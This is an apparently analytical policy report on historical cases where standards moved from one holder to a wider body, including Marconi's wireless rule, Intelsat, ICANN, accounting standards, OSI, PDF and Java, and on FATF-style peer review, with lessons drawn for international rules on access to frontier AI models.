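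The Germans had a commercial interest as well as a grievance, because German firms made a competing system. In 1903 those firms merged their wireless businesses into a new company, Telefunken. At the conference in Berlin that August, the German chairman argued that wireless was too young for any one system to dominate and that only free competition would improve it. The minutes, published in English as *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903), show that seven of the nine delegations agreed to recommend that coastal stations be required to serve every ship, whatever its equipment.

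Britain and Italy made reservations. Italy's contracts obliged it to keep the details of Marconi's installations secret. The British government had no power to impose conditions on a company that set up a wireless station. J. C. Lamb, the chief British delegate, doubted that Parliament would grant that power if the controls harmed those who had already built a service. He suggested compensating them through a higher charge on messages from ships with rival sets.

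Parliament passed a licensing law the following year. In August 1904, while the company was negotiating for its licence, the Post Office made it agree that if Britain joined a future convention, Marconi would exchange messages with all systems and release Lloyd's and the Admiralty from their promises not to. In return, it would receive an extra payment on each such message for seven years. The company had good reason to sign because the Post Office controlled the inland telegraph, and, as the war secretary, Richard Haldane, later told the Commons, Marconi could not carry on its business unless its messages could travel on to London.

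### The convention of 1906

Twenty-seven states met in Berlin in October 1906 and signed a convention on 3 November. Article 3 obliged coastal stations and ships to exchange telegrams "without distinction of the wireless telegraph system" (translation from the Department of the Navy's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention*, 1907). Article 1 required each government to impose the rules on private companies, though the convention allowed wide exceptions.

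| Exception | Condition |
|---|---|
| Naval and military stations | They still had to answer distress calls and avoid interference |
| Coastal stations that a government chose to exempt | The government had to provide an open station in the same region; 18 states gave up this option |
| Stations reserved for a limited service | The limit had to depend on the purpose of the messages or on other grounds unrelated to equipment |
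| Systems unable to communicate with others | The cause had to be the nature of the system, not a device added to block rivals |
| Ships of states outside the convention | Coastal stations could refuse to send them messages |

Communication between ships was more controversial. In 1903 the American delegates had opposed regulating it, because nobody could enforce such a rule on the high seas. By 1906 they had changed their minds, partly because a Marconi-equipped steamer had refused to help a US government vessel find a drifting wreck. Howeth writes that Britain's chief delegate told them his side would fight the proposal "tooth and nail". The Americans got it adopted as a separate agreement, which was signed by 21 states but not by Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia or Portugal.

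Howeth, who relies on the American delegates' reports, calls the conference a British defeat. Sydney Buxton, the British minister in charge of the Post Office, told Parliament that his delegates had secured every condition in their instructions and failed only over the extra charge. Both sides wanted to claim success at home, but Buxton's account fits the earlier record better. Britain had been ready since 1904 to accept open coastal stations if the Admiralty got its safeguards, so some of its resistance in Berlin was probably bargaining. The conference rejected the extra charge because it would have made other countries help pay Marconi, so the British government had to pay the company itself.

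### Ratification in London, Rome and Washington

British opponents of the convention made a serious case that Britain should not give up the best network in the world to help German manufacturers, and that Persia or Uruguay should not have the same vote as the largest maritime power. They also feared that fixed wavelengths would hold back a technology that was changing every month.

Buxton replied that the convention would go ahead without Britain. If British stations stayed closed, neighbouring countries would build their own stations across the Channel. Those stations would interfere with British ones and take their revenue, and Britain would have no control over them in wartime. Marconi's refusals were also putting many British ships at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. And Britain could leave the convention at a year's notice.

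A divided select committee recommended ratification. In July 1907 Haldane told the Commons that the company had "contracted themselves out of any monopoly right", according to Hansard (1907), and the House rejected a protest motion without a formal count. Britain ratified, and the convention took effect on 1 July 1908. Italy had signed on the understanding that it could ratify only when its Marconi contracts expired, or earlier if the company agreed.

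The United States, which had pushed hardest for the rule, took much longer to ratify the treaty. Griggs told a Senate committee in January 1908 that the treaty would take his company's property without adequate compensation, and another American wireless company also objected. Officials from the army, the navy and the commerce department answered that a narrower duty, covering only distress calls, would not work because the operator receiving a call would still decide whether it was urgent. Republican senators shelved the treaty in an election year.

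In June 1910, before the Senate had approved the Berlin convention, Congress passed a law requiring large passenger ships leaving American ports to carry wireless. Under Section 2, a set qualified only if the company installing it promised in writing to exchange messages with other systems. The Senate approved the convention on 3 April 1912.

### The *Titanic* and the London conference

The *Titanic* sank twelve days later. The liner *Carpathia* picked up the survivors, and another steamer, the *Birma*, which had no Marconi set, asked whether the *Carpathia* needed help or stores. The *Carpathia*'s Marconi operator first replied "Wait" and some hours later "Shut up", according to *Wireless Telegraphy* (1912) in the New Zealand newspaper *Dominion*. The newspaper added that Marconi operators were still under instructions not to communicate with other systems.

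The *Carpathia* had just left New York, where the 1910 law applied. Although an exhausted operator might have been rude to anyone, a written promise made on shore had apparently not changed what operators did at sea, and the American delegates of 1903 had been right about enforcement.

The next conference opened in London on 4 June 1912. The company's own magazine, The Marconigraph, acknowledged in *The International Conference* (1912) that discussion of maritime disasters had greatly increased public interest in the meeting. Within ten days Britain, Italy and Japan had accepted ships' duty to communicate with each other, and the company announced that it had given up its rule. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that now oversees the radio treaties, describes the result in *International Radiotelegraph Conference (London, 1912)* as an "absolute recognition" of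 free intercommunication. The new convention moved the ships' duty into the main text and kept the exception for systems technically unable to comply. Britain deposited its ratification on 2 June 1913, according to His Majesty's Stationery Office's *International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1913), and the convention took effect a month later.

### Did the treaty end the rule?

The rule ended at different times in different places, which makes it possible to separate the causes.

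| Where Marconi refused rivals | What ended the refusals | Role of the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| British coastal stations | The 1904 licence terms; the Post Office also agreed to take over the stations in 1909 | Joining the convention triggered the licence terms |
| Large passenger ships leaving US ports | The 1910 law, at least on paper | None directly, because the United States had not ratified |
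| British ships at sea | The company's own announcement in 1912 | The duty took effect a year later |

Governments ended Marconi's rules at coast stations mainly through national licensing. A treaty could not bind Marconi directly, so Britain bound the company through the licences it needed. The treaty still mattered because Marconi had agreed to open its stations only if Britain joined a convention. Without one, the government would have had to renegotiate or force the company to open them.

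The commercial explanation is weaker. Stephen Gwynn, an Irish MP who defended Marconi in 1907, predicted that competing companies would come to exchange messages out of mutual interest. By 1912 Marconi did have less to lose from doing so, because it had formed a joint company with Telefunken for German ships in 1911 and its American branch was taking over its largest US competitor. But in April 1912 its operators were still refusing to exchange messages with other systems, so mutual interest had not been enough by itself.

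Germany's support for its own manufacturers explains why the campaign began, but Germany could not force a British company to do anything on British soil. The Admiralty could probably have stopped Britain from joining, but it supported the convention once its own stations were exempt and it could keep secret equipment. The sinking of the *Titanic* probably explains why Britain and the company gave way so quickly on communication between ships, which Britain had opposed in 1906, but it cannot explain the open coastal stations or the Senate's vote, both of which came before the sinking.

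### What carries over to AI

The way governments dealt with Marconi could work for some AI access rules. They removed one clause from the company's rules and let the company keep running its service. The convention's international bureau in Berne only collected and circulated information, and each government enforced the duty at home. A treaty on AI could likewise require the home state to impose a single duty on its developers, such as treating a bank in Frankfurt like a bank in New York if both pass the same security checks. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could make Anthropic cut customers off. Making a developer serve a customer is a different power, and the government might need a new law for it, as Britain did in 1904.

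The American government may not share Britain's motives for ending Marconi's rule. The rule hurt British shipowners, who had influence in London. The banks that waited longest for Mythos were mostly foreign, so the American government is under less pressure at home to open access. Buxton's other argument, that the rest of the world would go ahead anyway, would apply only if other countries had comparable models.

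The exception for limited services suggests how to word a fair access rule. A station could restrict its service because of the purpose of the messages, but not because of who had made the ship's equipment. A similar rule could let an AI developer refuse dangerous uses, but not refuse customers for commercial advantage. This would be harder to enforce than the wireless rule, because anyone could tell that a Marconi station had not answered, whereas a rejected applicant for Mythos cannot tell whether the reason was safety. Refusals based on nationality would be especially hard to judge, because nationality can be a pretext in one case and a real security concern in another.

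Wireless and AI differ most in the effect of wider access. Each ship that joined the network made wireless more useful to the others and made the sea safer. When a model can find security flaws, a new user may protect an important system with it, but may also misuse it or have their password stolen by someone who will. If Anthropic had a duty to serve everyone "without distinction", it would have to serve extortionists too.

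This also changes what happens when a state refuses to join. A country that stayed out of the 1906 convention mostly harmed its own ships, because coastal stations elsewhere could refuse to send them messages. The convention could therefore start with whichever states ratified it. If a treaty restricted access to a dangerous model, a country that stayed out could sell a similar model to customers turned away elsewhere, and much of the harm would fall on the states that had joined.

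## What happened when other standards passed from one holder to a wider body?

Marconi gave up its rule on wireless access under pressure from governments, but holders of other standards have often handed them over by agreement. In the five cases below, the old holders range from a satellite company to a single computer scientist, and most of them kept something valuable. Control passed to a body of states in only one case, that of the satellite organisation Intelsat, which became a private company 28 years later.

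### Intelsat

In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with shareholders, to build a worldwide satellite system with foreign partners. Some senators wanted the United States to own the system alone and lease out capacity, and they filibustered the bill. The Kennedy administration preferred to share ownership. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it wanted to win a quick victory in the space race, gain influence in developing countries, and stop the telephone company AT&T from building its own system that served only rich countries.

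The first agreement with other governments dates from August 1964, and its text is in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each country's telephone authority or company had votes in proportion to its share of the costs. Comsat had 61.0%, and Britain was second with 8.4%. As manager, Comsat also ran the satellites and selected most of the contractors. A committee of the larger shareholders supervised Comsat and decided which ground stations could connect to the satellites, so it controlled an access rule as well as equipment.

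The voting rules kept Comsat in control for as long as the agreement lasted. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% in total, so Comsat's initial 61% share could not fall below 83% of that, or about 50.6%. It could win ordinary votes alone, and the partners could decide nothing without it. On fourteen subjects, including budgets and the technical standards for ground stations, Comsat needed another 12.5 percentage points, which was more than any single partner had. If the committee was still deadlocked after 60 days over certain budgets, contracts or launches, 8.5 points were enough. Canada, Australia and Japan started with exactly 8.5 between them, so if they sided with Comsat, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it.

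European governments had thought about threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted Comsat's terms partly because the terms were temporary. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the US government then had three months to convene a conference. The drafters hoped to have a new agreement in force by 1970, but they set no date for the old one to lapse, so Comsat would stay in control if the talks failed.

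The Intelsat talks took 27 months. In Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969, recalled that its first chairman had expected to finish in a single meeting. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began, and they wanted an international organisation instead of an American one. European governments also wanted the right to launch regional satellites, which the United States at first opposed. Japan and Australia drafted a compromise in 1970 that settled many of the disputes. The members agreed on a final text in May 1971, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981), and it took effect in February 1973.

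| | 1964 agreement | 1973 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Largest holder's vote | 61.0% at first, never below about 50.6% | At most 40% on the board |
| Who could block an important decision | Comsat alone | The largest holder, if at least three other governors joined it |
| Bodies with one vote per member | None | An assembly of governments and a meeting of shareholders |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |
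| Separate regional systems | Against the aim of a single system | Possible after consultation |

The 40% cap alone would not have ended the American veto, because important decisions needed two thirds of the votes on the board. The drafters therefore added a second way to pass them. A decision also passed if no more than three governors withheld their support, however many votes those governors had.

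Washburn thought that Comsat's managers gave up the veto because they considered the change inevitable. Other countries' use of the satellites was growing faster than American use, so Comsat's share would have shrunk anyway. Washburn had the impression that Comsat's chairman felt the outcome as a personal defeat. Even so, Comsat remained the largest shareholder and ran the satellites for another six years, and the headquarters stayed in Washington. American manufacturers had also done well. Foreign firms received only 28% of the $106 million contract for the fourth series of satellites, according to *INTELSAT* (1975).

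The US government kept the power to let other companies compete with Intelsat, which turned out to matter more. A member that wanted a separate international system had to consult the others, who could find that the system would do Intelsat "significant economic harm". Katkin (2005), in *Communication Breakdown*, describes this as a veto that Intelsat probably could not enforce. The treaty allowed only recommendations, and Washburn confirmed that the negotiators had debated sanctions at length and left them out. In 1984 President Reagan decided that the United States needed competing systems. All 108 other members supported a resolution against them, but the American regulator authorised the first one.

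By 1999 only 22% of Intelsat's traffic went to or from the United States, but the next year Congress passed a law requiring Intelsat to privatise. The process began in 2001. Katkin shows that Intelsat's managers had come to want privatisation too. They were losing business to fibre-optic cables and had to negotiate with more than 140 members before they could respond. A small treaty organisation remained to make sure that the new company kept serving poor countries.

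The research group Forethought recommends early Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AI that matches the most capable people at almost all economically relevant mental work. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* includes a draft treaty. Weighted votes would meet the objection that equal votes are unfair to the states with most at stake. But Congress created Comsat to share the system, and Comsat needed ground stations on foreign soil before it could connect anyone. Anthropic is under no such instruction, and its foreign customers need only an internet connection. Forethought argues that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, which gives those allies something to bargain with. However, Forethought concentrates on Intelsat's early years. The later ones are less encouraging, because the United States,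 which had built the system, licensed Intelsat's competitors and then legislated for its sale.

### The internet's names and numbers

The root zone is the master list of internet address endings, such as .com and .fr. Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, oversaw the naming system from the late 1980s as head of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), according to the Internet Hall of Fame. The US Department of Defense paid for his work under a contract. But no law or treaty required the operators of the root servers, the machines that give out copies of the list, to do what he asked.

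In January 1998 Postel emailed some of these operators and asked them to take their copies from his machine instead of the one they had been using at Network Solutions, the company that maintained the master copy under a federal contract. According to the Hall of Fame, he redirected eight servers, though Tech Monitor reported five at the time. Gerry Sneeringer, whose university ran one of them, told a reporter that Postel was "the authority here" (article reprinted in Domain Mondo, 2015).

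Several of the internet's central machines changed their source because Postel sent an email. He had not told Network Solutions or the government beforehand, Tech Monitor reported, and some people thought he was trying to hijack the internet. Postel called the change a test. Two former colleagues, writing in Carpenter's *Jon Postel's papers* (2025), remember it as a demonstration that moving the root was easy if the operators trusted the person who asked.

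Postel died nine months later. Near the end he was working on the bylaws of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the Californian non-profit company that would take over his job. The US Department of Commerce had announced in June 1998 that it would leave the internet's names to the private sector and withdraw by September 2000 at the latest, but it stayed until 2016. In the meantime ICANN did Postel's old job under a government contract, and the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, had to authorise each change to the root zone.

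The pressure on the US government to leave came mostly from abroad. At UN summits in 2003 and 2005, several governments objected that a single state supervised something everyone used, and some wanted a UN agency, the ITU, to take over. The NTIA's role became much harder to defend after Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, although the role had no technical connection with the surveillance. The heads of the main internet organisations then called for faster change.

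In March 2014 the NTIA announced that it would step back once the internet's companies, engineers and users had agreed on a plan. The plan needed broad support and had to keep the system secure, open and useful to its customers. The agency said it would not accept "a government-led or an inter-governmental organization solution". Opinion in Congress was similar. One of the American statements that ICANN (2014) collected was that the contract should "under no circumstances" pass to a government. CircleID (2014) reported that even Hamadoun Touré, who led the ITU, welcomed the announcement and its support for a multistakeholder model.

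The US government had a respectable reason for its refusal, since some of the governments that wanted control of the root also censored the internet at home. It also had a more self-interested reason: a multistakeholder body in California would remain subject to American law, and American companies would be among its most active participants.

The work took a year longer than planned. The contract ended on 1 October 2016, after a federal court in Texas refused to stop the handover, as Strickling (2016) announced in *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*. New bylaws took effect at the same time. They allow the groups that make up ICANN to remove its directors, and give governments an advisory committee whose consensus advice the board can reject only by a 60% vote. Later that month the NTIA released Verisign, which by then maintained the root zone file, from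 its duty to get approval for changes. ICANN (2016) described the process as a transition to the private sector.

The United States gave up its power to approve changes to the internet's root zone but kept its jurisdiction over both ICANN and Verisign. By 2016 the approvals were largely a formality, yet it still refused to hand them to other governments. Its power over frontier models is much more than a formality, as the export-control order of June 2026 showed, so it would probably want at least as much say over who took over that power.

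### International accounting standards

Accounting is a case of codification. The law made a private body's rules compulsory, and the private body went on writing them.

In 1973 professional accountancy bodies from nine countries, including the United States, set up the International Accounting Standards Committee in London. Its members promised to promote its standards at home, but none could compel companies to use them. To get agreement, the committee often allowed two or more ways to account for the same transaction, so two companies could follow the same standard and still publish figures that weren't comparable.

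Stock markets created the demand for stricter standards. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz listed its shares in New York in 1993, it had to restate its accounts under American rules, which turned that year's profit of 615 million marks into a loss of about 1.8 billion. Other European companies wanted American investors too, and more of them would have had to adopt rules written by an American board in which Europe had no say. The committee's standards were the only serious alternative. The international association of securities regulators, IOSCO, agreed in 1995 to consider endorsing them if the committee completed a core set, and endorsed them in 2000.

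To become acceptable to regulators, the committee replaced its part-time national delegations in 2001 with a board of fourteen mostly full-time experts, the International Accounting Standards Board. In 2002 the European Union passed a regulation requiring about 7,000 listed companies to use the international standards in their group accounts from 2005. The requirement took effect 32 years after the committee was founded, although the decisive part of the process took only about ten.

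The board's new standards become binding in Europe only after the EU endorses them. In 2004 the European Commission left out parts of the standard on financial instruments after banks, especially French ones, objected. In October 2008, when bank assets were losing value fast, European governments pressed the board to let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting them at current market prices. The board changed the rule within days and skipped its normal consultation. A private body is evidently less independent than its constitution suggests if its main customer can withdraw legal recognition. In 2009 the board's parent foundation accepted a monitoring board of public authorities, which approves the foundation's trustees.

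The United States did not adopt the international standards for its own companies, although American accountants had helped to found the original committee. Its standard-setter agreed in 2002 to work towards common rules, and from 2007 its securities regulator let foreign companies list in New York with accounts under the international standards. But the regulator's staff finished a long study in 2012 without recommending that American companies switch, and those companies still use the American rules. The United States could keep its own standard because it had the largest capital market. In the earlier game with two regulators, going alone was worth far more than zero to the United States, and accepting each other's accounts raised that value further.

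Under a similar arrangement for AI, specialists would still write the technical standards, and public authorities would decide whether each new version had legal force. The United States could also recognise foreign tests without adopting them. However, European endorsement often takes a year or more, which is too slow for frontier models.

### OSI, the official standard that lost

Governments supported the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) standards for connecting computers much more openly than they ever supported the accounting committee, but OSI failed to displace an informal rival.

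In 1977 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of rules that would let computers from different makers communicate. At the time, IBM and other manufacturers sold networks that worked mainly with their own machines. The International Telecommunication Union's committee for telephone and telegraph services joined the work and published matching texts, so OSI had the support of a multilateral body as well as the national standards institutes. The overall design, which divides communication into seven layers, was published in 1984.

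By then the rival, TCP/IP, was already running. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn had begun to design it in 1973 with money from the US Defense Department's research agency, and the department's experimental network switched to it on 1 January 1983. The engineers who looked after TCP/IP had no official standing as a standards body and worked through a series of numbered memos, which Postel edited.

Public authorities tried to settle the contest through purchasing rules. Under a 1986 European Community decision, public buyers were to refer to the official standards in larger contracts. Britain wrote a purchasing profile for OSI, and from August 1990 US federal agencies had to ask for OSI in new network equipment. Even the Defense Department, which had paid for TCP/IP, planned to switch to OSI.

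The agencies bought the products but often did not use them. The American rule covered what an agency bought and did not stop it from running TCP/IP on the same machines. TCP/IP came free with a version of the Unix operating system that universities used widely, while OSI software was late and expensive. The OSI committees had also settled some disagreements by including both sides' preferences in the standard. For example, the telephone authorities wanted a network that set up a connection before sending anything, as a phone call does, while many computer engineers wanted one that sent each packet separately. Products that followed different options could comply with OSI and still be unable to exchange data.

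In 1992 the internet's architecture board proposed borrowing an OSI protocol to deal with a coming shortage of addresses. Internet engineers rebelled, and David Clark, one of their leaders, summed up their method as "rough consensus and running code". The US government dropped its requirement that agencies buy OSI products in 1995.

American public money paid for the design of TCP/IP, for the free software and for the university network that spread it, so the market alone does not explain its success. Governments had more effect when they paid for something that worked than when they told departments what to buy. Parts of OSI survived where they solved a problem that TCP/IP had left open. For example, browsers still check a website's identity with certificates in a format that began as part of the OSI programme.

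An international AI body could repeat the OSI committees' mistake by agreeing on a testing standard before anyone had built tests that met it. It would do better to publish tests that developers could run immediately. But AI testing differs from networking in two ways. Early users of TCP/IP gave others a reason to adopt it, because computers needed a shared protocol to communicate, whereas a developer gains much less from using the same safety tests as its rivals. A government can also ban the release of an untested model more easily than it could ban a network protocol.

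### PDF, Java and the Model Context Protocol

Companies sometimes give a standard away because they expect to earn more if it spreads than if they control it. Adobe introduced the Portable Document Format (PDF) in 1993 so that a document would look the same on any computer. Adobe published the specification and let others write software for the format, but it alone decided what the next version would contain.

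Adobe offered ISO the full PDF specification in January 2007, after ISO had already adopted restricted versions for printing and archiving. Adobe had reasons to act quickly, because governments had begun to ask for document formats that no single company controlled and Microsoft had just launched a competing format. ISO published the standard eighteen months later, in July 2008, and Adobe let anyone use the patents needed to implement it without payment. The next full version took nine years, whereas Adobe had issued eight versions in the thirteen years before the transfer. ISO's procedure explains only part of this slowdown, since a mature format needs fewer changes. Adobe no longer had the right to define PDF, but it kept the best-known software for reading and editing it.

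Sun Microsystems, by contrast, kept control of Java, a programming language whose programs are meant to run on any type of computer. In 1997 it obtained permission to submit Java to the joint technical committee of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Sun wanted Java to be an official standard but also wanted to control later versions, and the committee would not leave maintenance to one company. Sun then took Java to Ecma, an industry standards body in Geneva, but withdrew it from there too in December 1999 because of a dispute over copyright.

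Sun's caution was understandable, because it was suing Microsoft for distributing an incompatible version of Java and feared that a committee with Microsoft on it would allow more of the same. Java spread anyway, under a process in which other companies could take part but Sun kept the decisive powers. The risk to companies that had relied on Sun's goodwill became clear after Oracle bought Sun in 2010, since that goodwill did not bind the new owner. Oracle sued Google for copying parts of Java into the Android phone system, and the case lasted until the Supreme Court ruled for Google in 2021.

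Anthropic's Model Context Protocol moved to a wider body the fastest. The company released it in November 2024, and the following spring OpenAI and Google said they would support it. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that looks after shared software. Anthropic founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The fund's board controls the budget and admits new projects. Anthropic gave up ownership but kept most of its influence, because the protocol's existing maintainers, some of them Anthropic employees, kept the technical decisions.

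Giving the protocol away made commercial sense for Anthropic. Rivals could build on it without worrying that Anthropic would change it to hurt them, and every new tool that used it also worked with Claude. Letting a committee decide who can use the Mythos model would not increase Anthropic's sales, and the company might still be blamed for an attack. That is probably why Anthropic gave the protocol away within thirteen months but still reserves "sole discretion" over access to Mythos.

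Evaluation norms are in between. Tests cost money and can delay a release, so a developer that already runs them gains if its competitors have to run them too. It therefore has more reason to hand these norms to a body that can bind every developer than to one that binds only the companies that volunteer.

### The cases compared

| Standard | Old holder | What forced the change | Instrument | Time | What the old holder kept | New holder |
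|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Comsat | Pressure from members and a built-in duty to renegotiate | Treaty | 8½ years, 1964–1973 | The largest vote, six more years as manager, a Washington headquarters | A body of states |
| Internet names and numbers | Postel, then the US government | Foreign objections, sharper after 2013 | Contract with ICANN, then its expiry | 18 years, 1998–2016 | US jurisdiction over ICANN and Verisign | A multistakeholder body |
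| Accounting | A private committee | Cross-border share listings and fear of American rules | EU regulation | 32 years, 1973–2005 | The writing of the standards, by a successor board | The same private organisation, under public supervision |
| OSI | The engineers behind TCP/IP | Government purchasing rules, which failed | Formal standards | 18 years, 1977–1995 | Everything | None |
| PDF | Adobe | Demand for open formats and a rival from Microsoft | Submission to ISO | 18 months, 2007–2008 | The leading software | ISO |
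| Java | Sun | Sun's own wish for official status | Two submissions, both withdrawn | 2 years, 1997–1999 | Everything | None |
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | Rivals' need for a neutral owner | Gift to a foundation | 13 months, 2024–2025 | Employees among the maintainers | An industry foundation |

Only one of the seven standards passed to a multilateral body in the strict sense. That body was Intelsat, and even its board consisted of telephone authorities and companies, with a private firm casting the American vote. ISO's members are national standards institutes, governments only advise ICANN, and the foundation that owns the Model Context Protocol belongs to industry. The EU is a union of states, but it did not take over writing accounting standards. Marconi's case involved a treaty but no international body that ran anything.

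These proportions are a poor guide to the odds because all the cases are well known, and a standard usually becomes well known because it moved or because a fight over it left records. Google's 90-day deadline for fixing security flaws, for example, has been an informal standard for more than a decade, and nobody has taken it over. A fair sample would contain many more like it, so this list probably makes handovers look more common than they are. The list also leaves out bodies that largely wrote their own standards, such as ICAO for civil aviation and FATF for money laundering, which makes multilateral bodies look rarer among standard-setters than they are.

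Like Marconi's wireless, these standards became more valuable as their use spread, so the old holder could share control and still gain overall. None of the old holders was deciding whom to trust with something dangerous.

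## How can an international body make standards bind without inspecting companies?

Some international bodies have made their standards bind by reviewing states instead of companies. The body writes a standard, governments put it into national law, reviewers judge how well each government applies it, and other governments or markets penalize those that fall short. This method has changed the law in dozens of countries. Most standard-setters have no service to withhold, as Intelsat did when it ran the satellites and could refuse to connect a ground station, and few can send inspectors into companies as the IAEA sends them into nuclear plants. Reviews work best on states that depend on foreign banks or airports, and less well on the United States, where the leading AI developers are.

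### The Financial Action Task Force

In the 1980s, cocaine profits were flowing through ordinary banks, and a country that tightened its own rules might only push the money into another country. The G7 leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989. According to LatestLaws, they convened the G7 states, the European Commission and eight other countries. They signed no treaty, and the founding text was a short paragraph in the summit declaration, as the Oxford researcher Robert Trager (2026) notes. The paragraph, which the compliance software company Tookitaki quotes, asked the group to assess existing cooperation and consider further preventive steps, but gave it no power to rate or penalise anyone.

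In April 1990 the group published forty recommendations, which told governments to make money laundering a crime and to have banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. According to CTIF-CFI's *FATF*, a page by Belgium's anti-money-laundering unit, the group expanded its remit from drug money to the proceeds of all serious crimes in 1996, and added terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. FATF now has 40 members, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its recommendations, according to RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026).

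Officials from other countries carry out the reviews, which FATF calls mutual evaluations. They grade a country's laws against each of the forty recommendations, from compliant to non-compliant. Then they visit for about two weeks and grade eleven outcomes, such as whether prosecutors win convictions for money laundering. They talk to banks during the visit, but only to find out how well the state supervises them. The country can dispute the draft, but it cannot veto the final report, which FATF publishes.

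Bad grades have fixed consequences. In the round of reviews that began in 2014, a country qualified for closer scrutiny if its laws fell short on 20 or more recommendations, or if reviewers rated six or more outcomes "low". It then had a year to improve. If it did too little, FATF agreed an action plan with it and put it on the grey list. The most serious cases go on the blacklist, which in late 2025 contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF tells its members to apply extra checks to any business with blacklisted countries.

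FATF does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries, but banks often make them anyway. Trager explains that a bank that mishandles a high-risk customer could face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollars. Many banks therefore avoid blacklisted countries altogether, and grey-listed ones pay more for banking and attract less investment. The European Union legally requires its banks to make extra checks on countries on its own high-risk list, which largely follows FATF's. FATF itself issues no fines, and much of its power comes from the American authorities, who can punish almost any bank that needs dollars.

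### South Africa on the grey list

South Africa shows how the procedure works. Reviewers visited in late 2019, after a decade in which associates of President Jacob Zuma had looted state companies and prosecutors had done little about it. They reported in October 2021 that the country's laws were deficient on 20 of the 40 recommendations and that its results needed major improvement on all 11 outcomes.

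In December 2022 South Africa's Parliament passed two laws that dealt with most of the legal gaps, including those in the rules on who really owns companies and trusts. By the government's count, only eight of the reviewers' 67 recommended actions were still open. FATF put the country on the grey list anyway in February 2023, because it also wanted to see the new laws used. The action plan had 22 items, including more investigations of complex money laundering and of terrorist financing. FATF accepted in June 2025 that South Africa had completed them, sent a team to confirm this, and removed the country from the list that October.

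South Africa was listed even though it had belonged to FATF since 2003. The plan also required investigations, which made it harder to get off the list by passing laws alone. It is difficult to say how much the listing cost, because South Africa had severe power cuts in the same period. The process took six years from the reviewers' visit to removal.

### Effects on laws and on money

FATF had publicly listed 98 countries by October 2022 and had removed 72 of them after reforms. Some of those countries would have reformed anyway. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), by the political scientist Julia Morse, compares how soon listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime in the form FATF requires. At the time, a country qualified for scrutiny if it fell short on at least 10 of the 16 most important recommendations. Listed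 countries changed their laws sooner, and the effect was stronger in countries that depended more on international markets. FATF's own disapproval was the same for all listed countries, so that difference suggests that fear of losing capital was a major reason they changed their laws.

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that loss for the International Monetary Fund in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and a machine-learning method to choose which of many economic variables to control for. Grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. In separate estimates, which do not add up to the total, foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other inflows such as bank loans by 3.6%.

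A fall of 7.6% of GDP would wipe out a normal year's inflows for many emerging economies. But countries are often listed when their institutions are deteriorating, which also drives investors away, and no statistical method can fully separate the two effects. Other studies found smaller effects. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) used records from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages, and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. Olga Balakina and colleagues (2017) found no general effect of blacklisting on international bank flows. The evidence that listing changes laws is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much it affects flows of money, though a credible chance of a large loss may be enough to make a finance minister act.

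### Paper compliance, poor countries and the club

A country can pass the right law and barely apply it. FATF reported in 2022 that countries had satisfactorily implemented 76% of its recommendations in their laws, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 jurisdictions it had assessed had only low or moderate ratings for preventing money laundering in banks and other businesses.

Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies follow FATF's standards, which require them to identify the customer. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), they posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to some 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, asking for help in setting up a company whose owner would stay hidden. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Firms in tax havens, which had been under the most pressure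 from FATF, followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries, and American firms were among the least likely to follow it. Mentioning FATF's rules in the email did not make firms more careful.

Compliance is also expensive for poor countries. A small state has to train financial investigators and keep registers of company owners, often for a very small banking sector. RUSI, a British security think tank, warns that FATF's new campaign against fraud will succeed only if the countries where fraud originates have the means to act. Listing can also hurt people who have not laundered money. When foreign banks leave, migrants' families pay more to receive money, and charities find it harder to send it. FATF accepted part of this criticism in 2024, when it decided to stop prioritising the least developed countries for listing unless they pose a significant risk, and to give them two years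 rather than one to improve.

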